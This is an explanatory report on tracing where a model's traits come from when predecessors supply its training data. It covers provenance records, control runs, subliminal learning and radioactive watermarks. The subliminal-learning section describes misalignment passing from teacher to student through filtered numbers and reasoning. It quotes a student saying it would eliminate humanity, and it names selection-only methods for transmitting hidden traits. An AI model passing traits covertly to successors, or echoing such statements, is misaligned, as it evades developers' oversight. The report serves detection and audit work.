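# Recording, marking and withholding AI-generated training data so that a model's traits can be traced

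## How models help train their successors, and what it means to trace a trait

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set through training. People wrote most of the text that early models learned from, but a growing share now comes from other models. A new model can learn useful skills from this text, but it can also pick up a pet phrase, a refusal to accept the current date, or a readiness to blackmail someone in a test scenario. Each of these is a trait, meaning a measurable tendency.

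A *predecessor* is an existing model that supplies data, labels, rewards or code to help developers train a later model, the *successor*. To trace a trait is to find out which predecessor, and which part of its contribution, the trait came from. Developers can prepare for this while they assemble the training data by recording how each item was produced, putting a detectable mark in it, or training a comparison model without it. They can also investigate without preparing, once a trait causes trouble.

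### Where one model shapes another

Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce chosen responses to prompts. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A *rollout* is one complete output for one prompt, including any reasoning before the answer. In *distillation*, one model (the *student*) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the *teacher*).

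A predecessor can contribute at any of these stages, most visibly by writing or rewriting training text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card from June 2026, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the Gemini 3 family as a generator of synthetic data for Gemini 3 Pro and its relatives, and adds that Google may also use fine-tuned internal models. The Gemini 3 family has at least eight members, so the disclosure doesn't show which version wrote what. Developers use model-written data because it works. On three code-search tests, the model in *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) scored an average of 15.81 points higher than the previous version after its developers added data written by Gemini, though part of the gain came before they added it.

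Predecessors also answer the prompts for SFT. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, models from two other companies, wrote the responses used to train the open model Olmo 3. A model can also replace a human rater by picking the better of two answers or by scoring rollouts during RL. Scores can introduce unintended habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward meant to encourage a playful personality also favoured talk of goblins. A model that filters data determines which data its successor is not trained on. A coding model may also write the scripts that sample, sort and mix the data, and a careless default in those scripts can change what the successor learns even if the training text contains nothing the predecessor wrote.

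Text scraped from the web contains more and more model output, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out. A developer may therefore train a model on the output of several earlier ones without intending to.

### Origin, presence and cause

The question "Where did this trait come from?" combines three questions: which model made a given item (*origin*), whether a model learned from another model's outputs at all (*presence*), and whether the trait would be absent without those outputs (*cause*).

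A hypothetical pipeline shows how much the answers can differ. A company uses two older models, Alder and Birch, to help train a successor, Cedar, on 10,000 prompts. Alder answers 6,000 of them. For each of the other 4,000, Birch writes two drafts and Alder picks the one that goes into training. After training, Cedar opens 20 of every 100 answers with an apology, compared with 2 of every 100 for its base model.

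The company kept a log of authors. Of the 2,000 training answers that open with an apology, Alder wrote 1,600 and Birch 400. The log establishes who wrote the apologies, but not what caused Cedar's habit. To test whether Alder's answers were necessary, the company trains Cedar again with a third model's unapologetic answers in place of Alder's 6,000. Cedar still apologises 18 times in 100, so they were not. In another run, the company also replaces Alder's choices between Birch's drafts with coin tosses, and the rate drops to 3. Alder had therefore caused the apologies through its choices. Because Birch wrote every apology in the second run's training data, someone relying on the log, though it was accurate, would have blamed the wrong model. The company would need yet another run to find out whether Alder's answers alone would have been enough to cause the habit.

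Suppose an outsider can examine only the first Cedar, and finds in its outputs traces of a mark that Alder's text carried. This establishes presence, but it doesn't identify the answers involved and isn't evidence about the apologies. A record of origin doesn't establish presence either, because the log might list 6,000 answers by Alder that a filter removed the night before training. To rule that out, the company needs a *manifest*, a fixed, versioned list of exactly which items entered a training run.

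A text's origin is easy to lose once another model has reworded it. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) could identify a passage's generator from the text alone with 98.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a style rewrite, even though machine text could still be distinguished from human text almost perfectly.

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs cannot always tell whether it learned from a suspected teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) proves that an auditor choosing between two equally likely training histories can reach a balanced accuracy of at most (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the output distributions the histories produce. TV runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. If both histories produce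 the same behaviour, the auditor can do no better than chance. So even if a test finds nothing, the model may have learned from the suspected teacher, perhaps at an earlier stage.

Showing that data caused a trait requires comparing training runs. A *control run* follows the same recipe as another run, except that developers withhold or replace one contribution. In a *removal run* they delete the suspect items; in a *replacement run* they keep the prompts and have a different model answer them, as the company did with Alder's. Because retraining is expensive, researchers have also developed *training data attribution*, a set of methods that estimate, usually without retraining, how much each item affected a behaviour. These estimates need checking. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models pretrained on artificial tables, treats whether high-scoring items share an informative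 origin and whether removing them changes the behaviour as separate questions, because the answer can be yes to one and no to the other. Existing software also separates origin from effect. Lineage tools can recover the dataset version and code behind a model, and attribution tools can score items, but *Traceprop* (2026) found no existing attribution tool that linked its scores back to source files.

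Chang and Zhu (2026) say in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* that knowing what produced each item is necessary but not sufficient for attributing a behaviour to that item. This is about right, though arguably it is necessary only for claims about particular sources. A company can learn that a whole batch of data matters without knowing who wrote any of it.

### Why reading the data is not enough

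*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence against relying on the obvious shortcut of searching the training data and removing whatever shows the trait. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

In their main experiment, the researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384. To keep out words, a filter discarded every completion that broke a strict format. The researchers then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same starting model, on the remaining lists without the owl instruction, and asked it about its favourite animal. Students trained this way named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals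 in data* (2026). The control student had also trained on numbers, so number training alone does not explain the difference.

Misalignment, here meaning a broad tendency to give harmful answers, passed from teacher to student in the same way. Students of a misaligned teacher gave more harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that one student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, replied that "the best way to end suffering is by eliminating humanity". In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked harmless. Students of the misaligned teacher still became misaligned, but the controls did not.

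Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters may have missed something, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Cloud and colleagues read many examples by hand and had language models search for the trait, but neither method found it reliably. Their stronger argument is that the effect mostly vanished when the student had a different base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student, whereas a leftover reference to owls, however faint, should have affected both.

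They also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small change *d* to those weights gave the teacher its trait. For any input, let *J* be the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. A training step that reduces this difference, measured by squared error, moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of *JᵀJd*. The inner product of that movement with *d* is a positive multiple of |*Jd*|², which cannot be negative. So a small enough step on any input, including lists of numbers, either moves the student partly in the teacher's direction or does not move it. If the starting weights differ, the difference in outputs is no longer about *Jd* and the argument fails. The theorem covers one tiny step of imitation, whereas real fine-tuning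 takes many steps on sampled text, so it explains why transfer is possible but not how strong it will be.

Later work has softened the condition that teacher and student share a base model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the *Nature* version, already allows for base models that are "behaviourally matched" instead. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separately varied factors such as initial weights and the order of the pretraining data in Pythia, a set of small research models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed the preference more strongly than every control student did, with a median gain among those of 35.3 percentage points. When initial weights and data order both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*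 (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on identical numbers from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, a Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of answers and a Llama student in a few percent. For number data, then, a shared base makes transmission much stronger but is not strictly required.

The gap may not hold for other kinds of training. Tang and colleagues also tried distillation in which the student writes all the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next token. This is a real version of Alder's picking of drafts, since the training text contains nothing the teacher wrote. A preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and sharing a base gave no consistent advantage among the small Pythia models.

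Researchers disagree about how much any of this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. Tang and colleagues got transfer with all weights trained, in a much smaller model, so "artifact" looks too strong. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait usually faded when the system prompt, the standing instruction ahead of a conversation, differed between training and testing. This criticism has held up better. Vo and colleagues saw the same fading in owl-loving models, although a measurement of the models' internal activity still detected the trait when the answers didn't mention owls. They had passed the preference down ten generations of models using only numbers as training data. The models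 mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers after the first step and 21.1% after the tenth, while the original base model mentioned them in none of 300 answers. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three starting teachers because most of those teachers' output passed the filter, so these rates are probably not typical.

A preference for owls is also a simple trait, and misalignment seems to transfer less completely. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), students became more misaligned but did not match their teachers. Subliminal learning is also not the only way traits get past a filter. Google DeepMind saw Gemini traits reach a successor in a pattern that subliminal learning does not easily explain. Traits can pass through ordinary prose as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found that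 training students on faithful paraphrases by an animal-loving teacher raised the same preference in them by up to 19 percentage points. The preference still transferred when the text contradicted it. A developer who reads the data and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the model that wrote it is free of unwanted traits.

### Four views of what to do about it

If the content of the data is an unreliable guide, developers need another way to trace traits, and people who work on the problem favor four different approaches. Some want a *provenance record* for every item, listing the generator's version, the prompt, the settings, the filters and the scores. Others would add a *watermark* to a predecessor's outputs, which is a statistical pattern that anyone with the key can detect. They rely on the watermark's *radioactivity*, meaning that a model trained on marked text shows detectable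 traces of the mark. A third group emphasizes control runs because they give direct evidence about cause. A fourth group thinks investigation can wait until a problem appears, because most traits are harmless and nobody knows beforehand which ones will need explaining.

People often combine these emphases from the literature. A control run needs a manifest to establish what it left out, and a developer who prefers to wait will still benefit from any records that someone kept.

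## The case for recording which model made each example, label and reward

The main reason to keep provenance records is that developers often can't reconstruct them later. When a script queries a model, the developer has the model's version, the prompt and the settings, and can save them with a few lines of code. A year later, the answer may be one of several million in a shuffled file that doesn't record which model wrote each one.

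### Guessing the author afterwards

Language models are good at telling which lab's model wrote a text, but they are much worse at identifying the exact model, so they are a poor substitute for records. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked five language models to name the author of stories, news articles and op-eds that 34 models from 11 labs had written. The three best named the right lab for at least 97% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five, named the exact model for 64% of the texts by three models that came out before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026. The detectors tended to name an older model from the same lab, which is little help in tracing a trait because two versions of a model can differ in that trait.

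Style can also point to the wrong lab. The same three detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with Anthropic's report that Moonshot had distilled Claude. If so, the detectors had detected a style that Kimi K3 learned from Claude.

A developer that knows it used only a few models has an easier task than these detectors, which had no list of candidates. It can collect samples from each model and train a classifier, as Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) did in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. With eight candidates from different families, their classifier identified which model wrote 81% of responses, compared with 12.5% by chance. Between two models of the Llama family, accuracy was only 61 to 72%, compared with 50% by chance. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* also tested one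 Llama model with a fine-tuning update added at gradually increasing strengths, and the classifier could barely tell most neighbouring strengths apart. Successive checkpoints of a model in training may be just as close. Accuracy among the eight candidates fell to 36% when the models rewrote existing text, and developers commonly use predecessors to rewrite web pages.

These figures are for single responses. Someone who knew that a thousand answers came from the same model could pool them and identify the model much more accurately, but they would already need a record to know which answers to pool. Labels and rewards have no style to identify a model by, since a judge's choice between two drafts is a single bit and a score of 0.7 is the same number whichever model gave it.

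### Two histories that leave the same data

Chang and Zhu make the point in a general form. They describe a chain from a source to a behaviour:

*z* → *x* → *m* → *r* → *b*

Here *z* is the source from which a model generated an item (a written scenario, for example), *x* is the item, *m* is the manifest that lists it, *r* is the training run and *b* is the behaviour. Anyone who claims that *z* contributed to *b* must be able to follow every arrow.

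Suppose item *x* has two possible histories. In the first, source *z* generated it. In the second, a different source generated an identical *x*, and somebody later attached *z* to it as a label without noting what the label meant. The manifest, the training run and the behaviour are the same in both. If someone asks which items behind *b* came from *z*, the right answer includes *x* only in the first history. But a method given only *x*, *m*, *r* and *b* has the same input in both, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. If the histories are equally likely, no algorithm can be right more than half the time, however much computing power it has, because the input doesn't show which source generated *x*.

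The argument is sound, but how much it matters depends on how often different sources produce identical items. Two models will almost never write the same essay, but they will often give the same short answer to a sum, and two competent judges will agree on many preference labels. The argument is therefore strongest for labels, rewards and short answers, which also offer the fewest stylistic clues to their source.

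Recording a model's name next to an item isn't enough either, because "model: Alder" could mean that Alder wrote the item, chose it or flagged it as suspicious. Chang and Zhu want every link to have a stated type, such as generated-from, selected-into, trained-on, detected-by or reviewed-as, and they want items with several sources to keep several links.

### What to write down

For a generated example, Chang and Zhu's minimum record includes a hash of the content (a short code, computed from the content, that changes if the content does), the source, the prompt, the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks tokens), and the versions of the generator and the code. It also includes the outcome of filtering, the manifest and the training run. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), which describes a data-generation tool from NVIDIA, recommends a similar list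 with judging rubrics and filter thresholds added. Neither list includes the generator's base model, which is worth recording so that an investigator can look for hidden traits first where the generator and the successor share a base.

The record has to identify the exact snapshot of the generator. In NVIDIA's tool, a pipeline refers to each model by an alias, and users can point the alias at a different server without changing the prompts, so the record must also store what the alias pointed to when the example was generated. The sample training record that Greco and colleagues print contains a database query, its validity and a relevance score, but no model name. The model is set in the dataset's configuration, which the tool can publish in a separate file, but that file may be left behind when someone mixes the dataset with another. Developers also cannot count on regenerating lost items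 from the configuration, because hosted models and outside tools change.

Rejected items belong in the record too. Greco and colleagues observe that "synthetic data is selected, not merely generated", and in one of their projects the pipeline produced 300,000 candidate database queries and kept 96,500. Suppose that 5% of the kept queries share an odd trait. Without the rejected queries, nobody can tell whether the filter made that trait more common. If 5% of all the candidates had it, the filter didn't change the rate. If only 1.6% had it and all of them were kept, the filter tripled the rate.

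The record for a *preference label* should include both drafts and their authors, the judge's snapshot and base model, the rubric (the written standard for judging), the order in which the judge saw the drafts, and the judge's full output. These details matter because selection can pass on hidden traits by itself. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes Logit-Linear Selection, a technique that only selects from existing preference data, choosing examples that agree with a teacher model prompted to have a trait.

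The record below is for one training answer in the hypothetical Cedar pipeline. Birch wrote two drafts and Alder chose between them, so the record covers both a generated example and a preference label.

| Field | Entry | Question it lets someone answer |
|---|---|---|
| Item and hash | cedar-sft-07312, hash 9f2c41 | Is this the exact text that Cedar trained on? |
| Generator snapshot | Birch 2.1, weights of 14 March | Which version wrote it? |
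| Generator's base model | Birch-base 2 | Does the writer share a base model with Cedar? |
| Prompt source | Support questions, version 3, row 4410 | Does the trait cluster around certain prompts? |
| Full prompt | Stored in full, with the system prompt | Did the instructions call for an apology? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.8, seed 51 | Was this a typical answer or a rare draw? |
| Filter decisions | Refusal filter 5: pass; length filter 2: pass | Did a filter make the trait more common? |
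| Judge snapshot and base | Alder 1.4, weights of 2 February; Alder-base 1 | Which model chose this draft? |
| Rubric | Helpfulness, version 6 | By what standard did it choose? |
| Choice and order | Second draft over first | Does the judge favour a position? |
| Rejected draft | cedar-sft-07312-a, no apology | What did the judge turn down? |
| Code | Sampling script, version 4be1a07, written by Alder | Did a script alter the mix, and which model wrote it? |
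| Manifest and run | Manifest 12, row 5902; Cedar run 1 | Did the item enter training, and in which run? |

An *RL reward* needs further fields, because the model that writes the rollouts changes throughout training. *Motif 3* (2026) tags every rollout with the version of the weights that generated it. One tag may not be enough if training updates the weights while long rollouts are still in progress, as in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), because several successive versions can then write parts of the same rollout. The record of such a rollout needs the first and last version, and preferably the tokens at which the weights changed.

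It also helps to know how likely the model was to behave this way before it was rewarded, which requires the probability of each token when the model generated it. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) stores these probabilities with the rollout because recomputing them later may give different numbers. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can already give different values. These projects keep such data to make training work, so part of the record needed to trace traits already exists in such pipelines, and developers only have to avoid deleting it.

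For each reward, the record should identify the version of the reward model or automatic checker and its rubric, which shows what the developers were rewarding. It should break the score into its components so that someone can check for side effects like OpenAI's goblins. It should also include the scores of the other rollouts for the same prompt. GRPO, the RL method used for Motif 3, compares each rollout with the others in its group. A score of 0.6 makes a rollout more likely if the group averages 0.4 and less likely if it averages 0.8, so the score alone isn't enough to tell how it affected the model.

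Some facts apply to a whole run and need recording only once. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists dataset versions, code versions, the software environment, training settings and random seeds. The record should also name any model that wrote the code, because the version history may credit only the engineer who saved it. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a working system that writes a manifest at each of five stages, from training to evaluation, and keeps one copy beside the files and another in a central registry. These manifests start at training, so they don't cover how the data was made. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) links log entries in a chain of hashes, which makes any later alteration visible.

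A developer who can't keep everything should give priority to what nobody can recompute, such as discarded drafts and the record of which snapshot of the model judged an answer. A count of the apologies in an answer is less urgent to record, because anyone can make it years later from the saved text.

### What one audit found missing

Chang and Zhu applied their scheme to a private pipeline that produces synthetic Japanese recordings of care workers handing over patients. The pipeline started with 32 handwritten scenarios, which models turned into structured notes, checklists of facts and then spoken-style Japanese text. Another model-based step checked the text, and a speech system converted it to audio in several voices.

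The audit examined 113 recordings, about an hour and a half of audio. Each had a unique ID and linked audio, a transcript, a note and a checklist, and the only gap was one empty field in one note. Chang and Zhu checked the later links, from manifest to training run to model behaviour, on a separate set of 221 recordings and could also follow these item by item. A fixed manifest listed the recordings and assigned each scenario to only one of the training, development and test sets. Two training runs had used the same 182 recordings from the training and development sets, and the stored outputs matched the 39 test recordings exactly.

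They could not do so at the start of the chain. The pipeline had stored the generators' names as floating aliases, which a provider can point at new weights at any time, so the same name in March and April might mean two different models. Individual recordings were not labelled with the speech system or the code that produced them. The prompt for the model-based check had no version number, so if anyone had edited it, nobody could tell which recordings had passed under the old wording. A merged file hid some of the scenarios, and a later batch lacked the record of a speech-recognition check. Chang and Zhu say such gaps create "equivalence classes of possible generation histories", meaning sets of different histories that fit the surviving data equally well.

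Preventing most of these gaps would have taken one extra field each. But the audit is very small, covering a single pipeline and recordings that staff had selected for internal review. Both authors work at Blossom AI and discuss offering access to the data, possibly for a fee. The audit illustrates how records fail in a pipeline whose builders were already keeping them, but it doesn't show how common such failures are.

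### Reconstructing the history of published models

In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) tried to work out which models and datasets had shaped four well-documented releases: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. They first spent many hours tracing one model by hand, but the result was still far from complete. They then built ModSleuth, a system of AI agents that reads the papers, dataset descriptions and code behind a release, records each model and dataset the release depended on, and then does the same for each of those.

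ModSleuth recovered 1,060 dependencies that held up when a second model checked the cited evidence. The best general-purpose system, working from a single prompt, found 314. Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge that ModSleuth and the checker may share blind spots, since ModSleuth runs on Claude Code and the checker was another Claude model.

They call a dependency *direct* if it affected the model's weights, for instance by writing, rewriting or filtering training data. An *indirect* dependency, such as an evaluation benchmark, influenced the developers' decisions without entering training. In a broader count of 1,654 dependencies, which includes links that the system found while investigating other releases, 72% were direct. Of these, 350 involved generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data, and only 28 involved building one model from another's weights. A record that tracked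 only which models were built from which weights would therefore have missed most of the ways that models shaped their successors.

The longest chains, in Olmo 3, had eight steps, but shorter chains can also hide a model. The main DR Tulu paper names OpenAI models as the source of its training data, but an appendix mentions data from a tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. SmolLM3 was trained on FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages selected by a classifier that had been trained on a Llama model's ratings. The Llama model may not have written any of the pages, and SmolLM3's own description doesn't name it, but its ratings helped determine which pages SmolLM3 was trained on. In several cases, the original developers had not known about the dependency.

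Good internal records alone would not have prevented this, because at least 75% of each release's dependencies came from outside the organisation that built it. A developer also needs its suppliers' records and an exact copy of what it received. After training one Olmo 3 model, its developers replaced some documents in the published data with a removal notice, so the published copy no longer matches what the model trained on.

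Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used a similar system to trace datasets. Starting from 83 popular ones, they reconstructed a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. The graph showed that the dataset Caco-1.3M contained 38% of the problems in Omni-MATH, a mathematics test. Its makers had never added the test themselves, and the problems had come in unnoticed from datasets further up the chain. A predecessor's answers can spread in the same way, and a developer who deletes one suspect dataset may leave copies of its contents in another. Links of this kind also still hold after the text has been rewritten, when methods that compare texts fail.

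Agents can now piece together a model's history afterwards, but in these two studies they found only what somebody had written down, so records still need to be made at the time. Adhikesaven and colleagues call their count a lower bound for this reason, and Li and colleagues say their system cannot recover sources that a dataset's creators failed to report or chose to hide. The releases that ModSleuth traced were also unusually open, and even there its results are mostly about whole models and datasets. A developer who knows that Claude contributed to DR Tulu's training data still doesn't know which answers Claude wrote.

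### Where an item came from and what it did

The main objection to relying on records is that they show where training data came from but not what effect it had. A perfect log of ten million answers doesn't reveal which of them, if any, gave a model a particular habit. Chang and Zhu concede this and call records necessary but not sufficient, since records identify the candidate causes and the units to test but don't measure any effect. In their own data, a later manifest contains everything in the first plus 92 more recordings. Comparing models trained on the two versions wouldn't isolate the effect of those additions, because the test set changed as well.

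*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies a hidden trait from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's weights, without access to the training data. This method could reveal what a model has picked up even when nobody kept a record, but it would not show which of several predecessors had passed it on.

A record that covers models' choices as well as their authorship can do more than list possible sources of a trait. In the Cedar example, the company needed control runs to trace the apologies to Alder's choices between Birch's drafts. Suppose it had also kept the rejected drafts, and that 500 of Birch's 8,000 drafts opened with an apology. Coin tosses would have selected about 250 of those, but Alder selected 400. That difference would have made Alder's choices an obvious possible cause before the company paid for a second training run. Only retraining could test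 whether they caused Cedar's habit, but the company could not have replaced Alder's choices with coin tosses unless it knew which choices Alder had made.

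## The case for marking the data so that its use can be detected later

A provenance record is stored apart from the text it describes and can be separated from it, whereas a watermark is part of the wording and goes wherever the text goes. Suppose the company in the Cedar example shuffles Alder's answers into a file with several million others and then loses the log. Style won't help much, since Desai and colleagues found that it rarely identifies the exact version of a recent model. But if Alder's answers carried a watermark, anyone with the key could still pick out all but the shortest. With the watermark that Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, about 100 tokens are enough to reduce the risk of a false match to one in a million.

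Marks also help where nobody made a record. Alder's answers may end up on web pages that the company later crawls for pretraining text, and they arrive with no log entry. An outside supplier may use a model without declaring it, or may not know that its workers use one. Sander and colleagues give the example of crowd workers who had ChatGPT do their tasks. Such a supplier's records would be wrong, and the company couldn't tell by reading them.

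According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the company is already watermarking Claude's text to comply with the EU AI Act, and about 190 organisations have signed the code of practice on marking AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the watermark, but in six older ones the watermark may be unreliable when users change the sampling settings, as people who generate training data often do. A developer with access to Anthropic's detector could check a supplier's batch before training on it, but Anthropic currently offers the detector only to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some companies that must check their own Claude outputs.

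### How the mark gets into the text

Watermarks exploit the fact that a model can often choose between several equally good words. The red-and-green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the easiest to follow. For each new token, the software that runs the model does the following:

1. It combines the last few tokens (the last two, say) with a secret key to produce a number. The same tokens and key always produce the same number.
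2. It uses that number to seed a random number generator, which puts a fixed share *g* of the vocabulary on a green list. The remaining tokens are red.
3. It adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for every green token and then draws the next token at random in the usual way.
4. It moves on by one token. The last two tokens are now different, so the green list is too.

Sander and colleagues made a quarter of the vocabulary green and used a bonus of 3, which multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 20. If the model gives "begin" (green) and "start" (red) equal probability before the bonus, it will write "begin" about 95% of the time. If it gives a red token a probability of 99.9%, it will still write that token at least 98% of the time. The mark therefore appears mostly where the wording can vary, and is sparse in code, arithmetic and statements of fact. Anthropic says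 the same of its own watermark, which works differently. For example, the watermark can't affect the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", because only "Mathematica" fits.

To check a text, someone with the key recreates the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are green. The share of green tokens should be close to *g* in unmarked text and is much higher in marked text. The check doesn't require the model that wrote the text.

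### Finding the mark in a student

Marked text contains more green tokens than chance would produce, so a student trained on it learns a slight preference for them. This effect makes the watermark radioactive. The preference exists only after token pairs that occurred in the training text, because the green lists for different pairs are unrelated. Sander and colleagues found that the ordinary detector is ineffective on a student's answers because most of an answer consists of contexts in which the student learned nothing about the key.

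A better test uses contexts that were probably in the student's training data. If the tester can see the student's token probabilities, they feed the student text written by the marked teacher and check whether each next token it predicts is green. If they can see only the student's text, they prompt the student with similar questions and score only the tokens that follow token pairs found in the teacher's marked text.

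Either way, the tester ends up with *T* scored tokens, of which *G* are green, and computes

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*))

Here *gT* is the expected number of green tokens if the student never trained on marked text, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. Suppose *T* is 10,000, *g* is 0.25 and *G* is 2,700. The expected number is 2,500 and the standard deviation is about 43.3, so *z* is 200/43.3, or about 4.6. A student that had never trained on marked text would score this high in about two of every million tests, a probability called the *p-value*. This student chose green tokens 27% of the time instead of the expected 25%. Nobody would notice that difference in a short sample, but over 10,000 tokens it is strong evidence that the student trained on marked text.

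The formula assumes that the scored tokens are independent, so the tester first has to remove repeated contexts, counting each only once. A given key determines whether "States" is green after "the United", so every occurrence of the phrase gets the same result. Suppose it is green and the phrase occurs 300 times among the 10,000 tokens. A student that never saw the watermark would then produce about 2,725 green tokens on average, for a *z* of 5.2.

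Copying causes a second problem, because these tests usually give the student marked text to read, and it may repeat green tokens from that text without having learned anything in training. The tester therefore also skips any token pair that has already appeared in what the student is reading. Sander and colleagues tested students that had not trained on marked data. When they counted each combination once but did not guard against copying, the average p-value in the text-only test was below 10⁻³⁰, a false alarm. With both precautions it was 0.42, close to the average of 0.5 expected from a sound test.

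### A key for each version

A company can give each version of a model its own key. Text by Alder 1.3 then looks unmarked when tested with Alder 1.4's key, however similar the two versions' styles are. To find out which versions Cedar learned from, the company tests Cedar with each key. More than one key may give a positive result, which is correct if Cedar trained on text from more than one version.

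Testing many keys makes false alarms more likely. At a threshold of 1%, one unused key has a 1% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 20 unused keys passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of keys. With 20 keys, a *z* of 4.6 has a corrected p-value of about 0.00004, which is still convincing. A *z* of 2.5 goes from 0.006 to 0.12, which is weak evidence. If the company also screens 50 models, it is running 1,000 tests and should multiply by 1,000.

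Giving each version of a model its own key also divides the evidence. If five versions of Alder each wrote 1% of the training text, the test for each key can use only that version's 1%. Anthropic describes its watermark as evidence that Claude was involved in a text, but doesn't say whether each version of Claude has its own key.

### How much marked text is enough

In their main experiment, Sander and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures containing from 0 to 100% marked data. The smallest amount of marked text they could detect depended on what the tester had access to.

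| What the tester has | Sees the student's token probabilities | Sees only the student's text |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text that the student trained on | 1% marked: p below 10⁻³⁰ | 1% marked: p below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Other marked text by the same teacher | 5% marked: p below 10⁻⁵ | 10% marked: p below 10⁻⁵ |

The best-known result, detection with only 5% of the training text marked, therefore requires access to the student's probabilities. A developer tracing a trait in its own successor model has that access, unlike an outsider investigating a rival's chatbot. A developer that has also kept the training file is in the easiest of the four situations. According to Sander and colleagues, without marks, existing tests worked only in that situation.

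The signal also weakens as the window, which is chosen in advance, gets longer. Even when all the training data was marked, the p-value in a text-only test rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a window of one token to 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. A long window produces so many different contexts that the student rarely sees the same one twice. The tester also has to guess roughly what the marked text was about. A student trained on marked English gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ when prompted in English, but about 0.01 when prompted in Catalan.

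Marking did little harm to the students' performance. Their average score on four benchmarks was 15.7 with fully marked data and 15.8 with unmarked data. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the student trained on fully marked data scored 31.0 and the one trained on unmarked data scored 33.6, but students trained on partly marked data scored higher than both, so the difference may be noise. The mark also remained detectable after some further training. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student on data that was 10% marked and then again on conversations written by people. The second round raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence, but a successor may go through much more training after training on the marked text.

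### Improving on the green list

A green list makes the model use some words more often than it otherwise would. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta that changes only the source of the randomness. The key and the last three tokens assign each candidate token a number *R* between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. For example, if the model gives "begin" a probability of 0.7 and "start" 0.3, and their numbers are 0.8 and 0.6, they score 0.73 and 0.18, so the software picks "begin". If their numbers are 0.5 and 0.9, they score 0.37 and 0.70, so it picks "start". Averaged over all the numbers the key could assign, it picks "begin" exactly 70% of the time, the same as without a watermark. But the tokens it picks tend to have high values of *R*, which someone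 with the key can detect.

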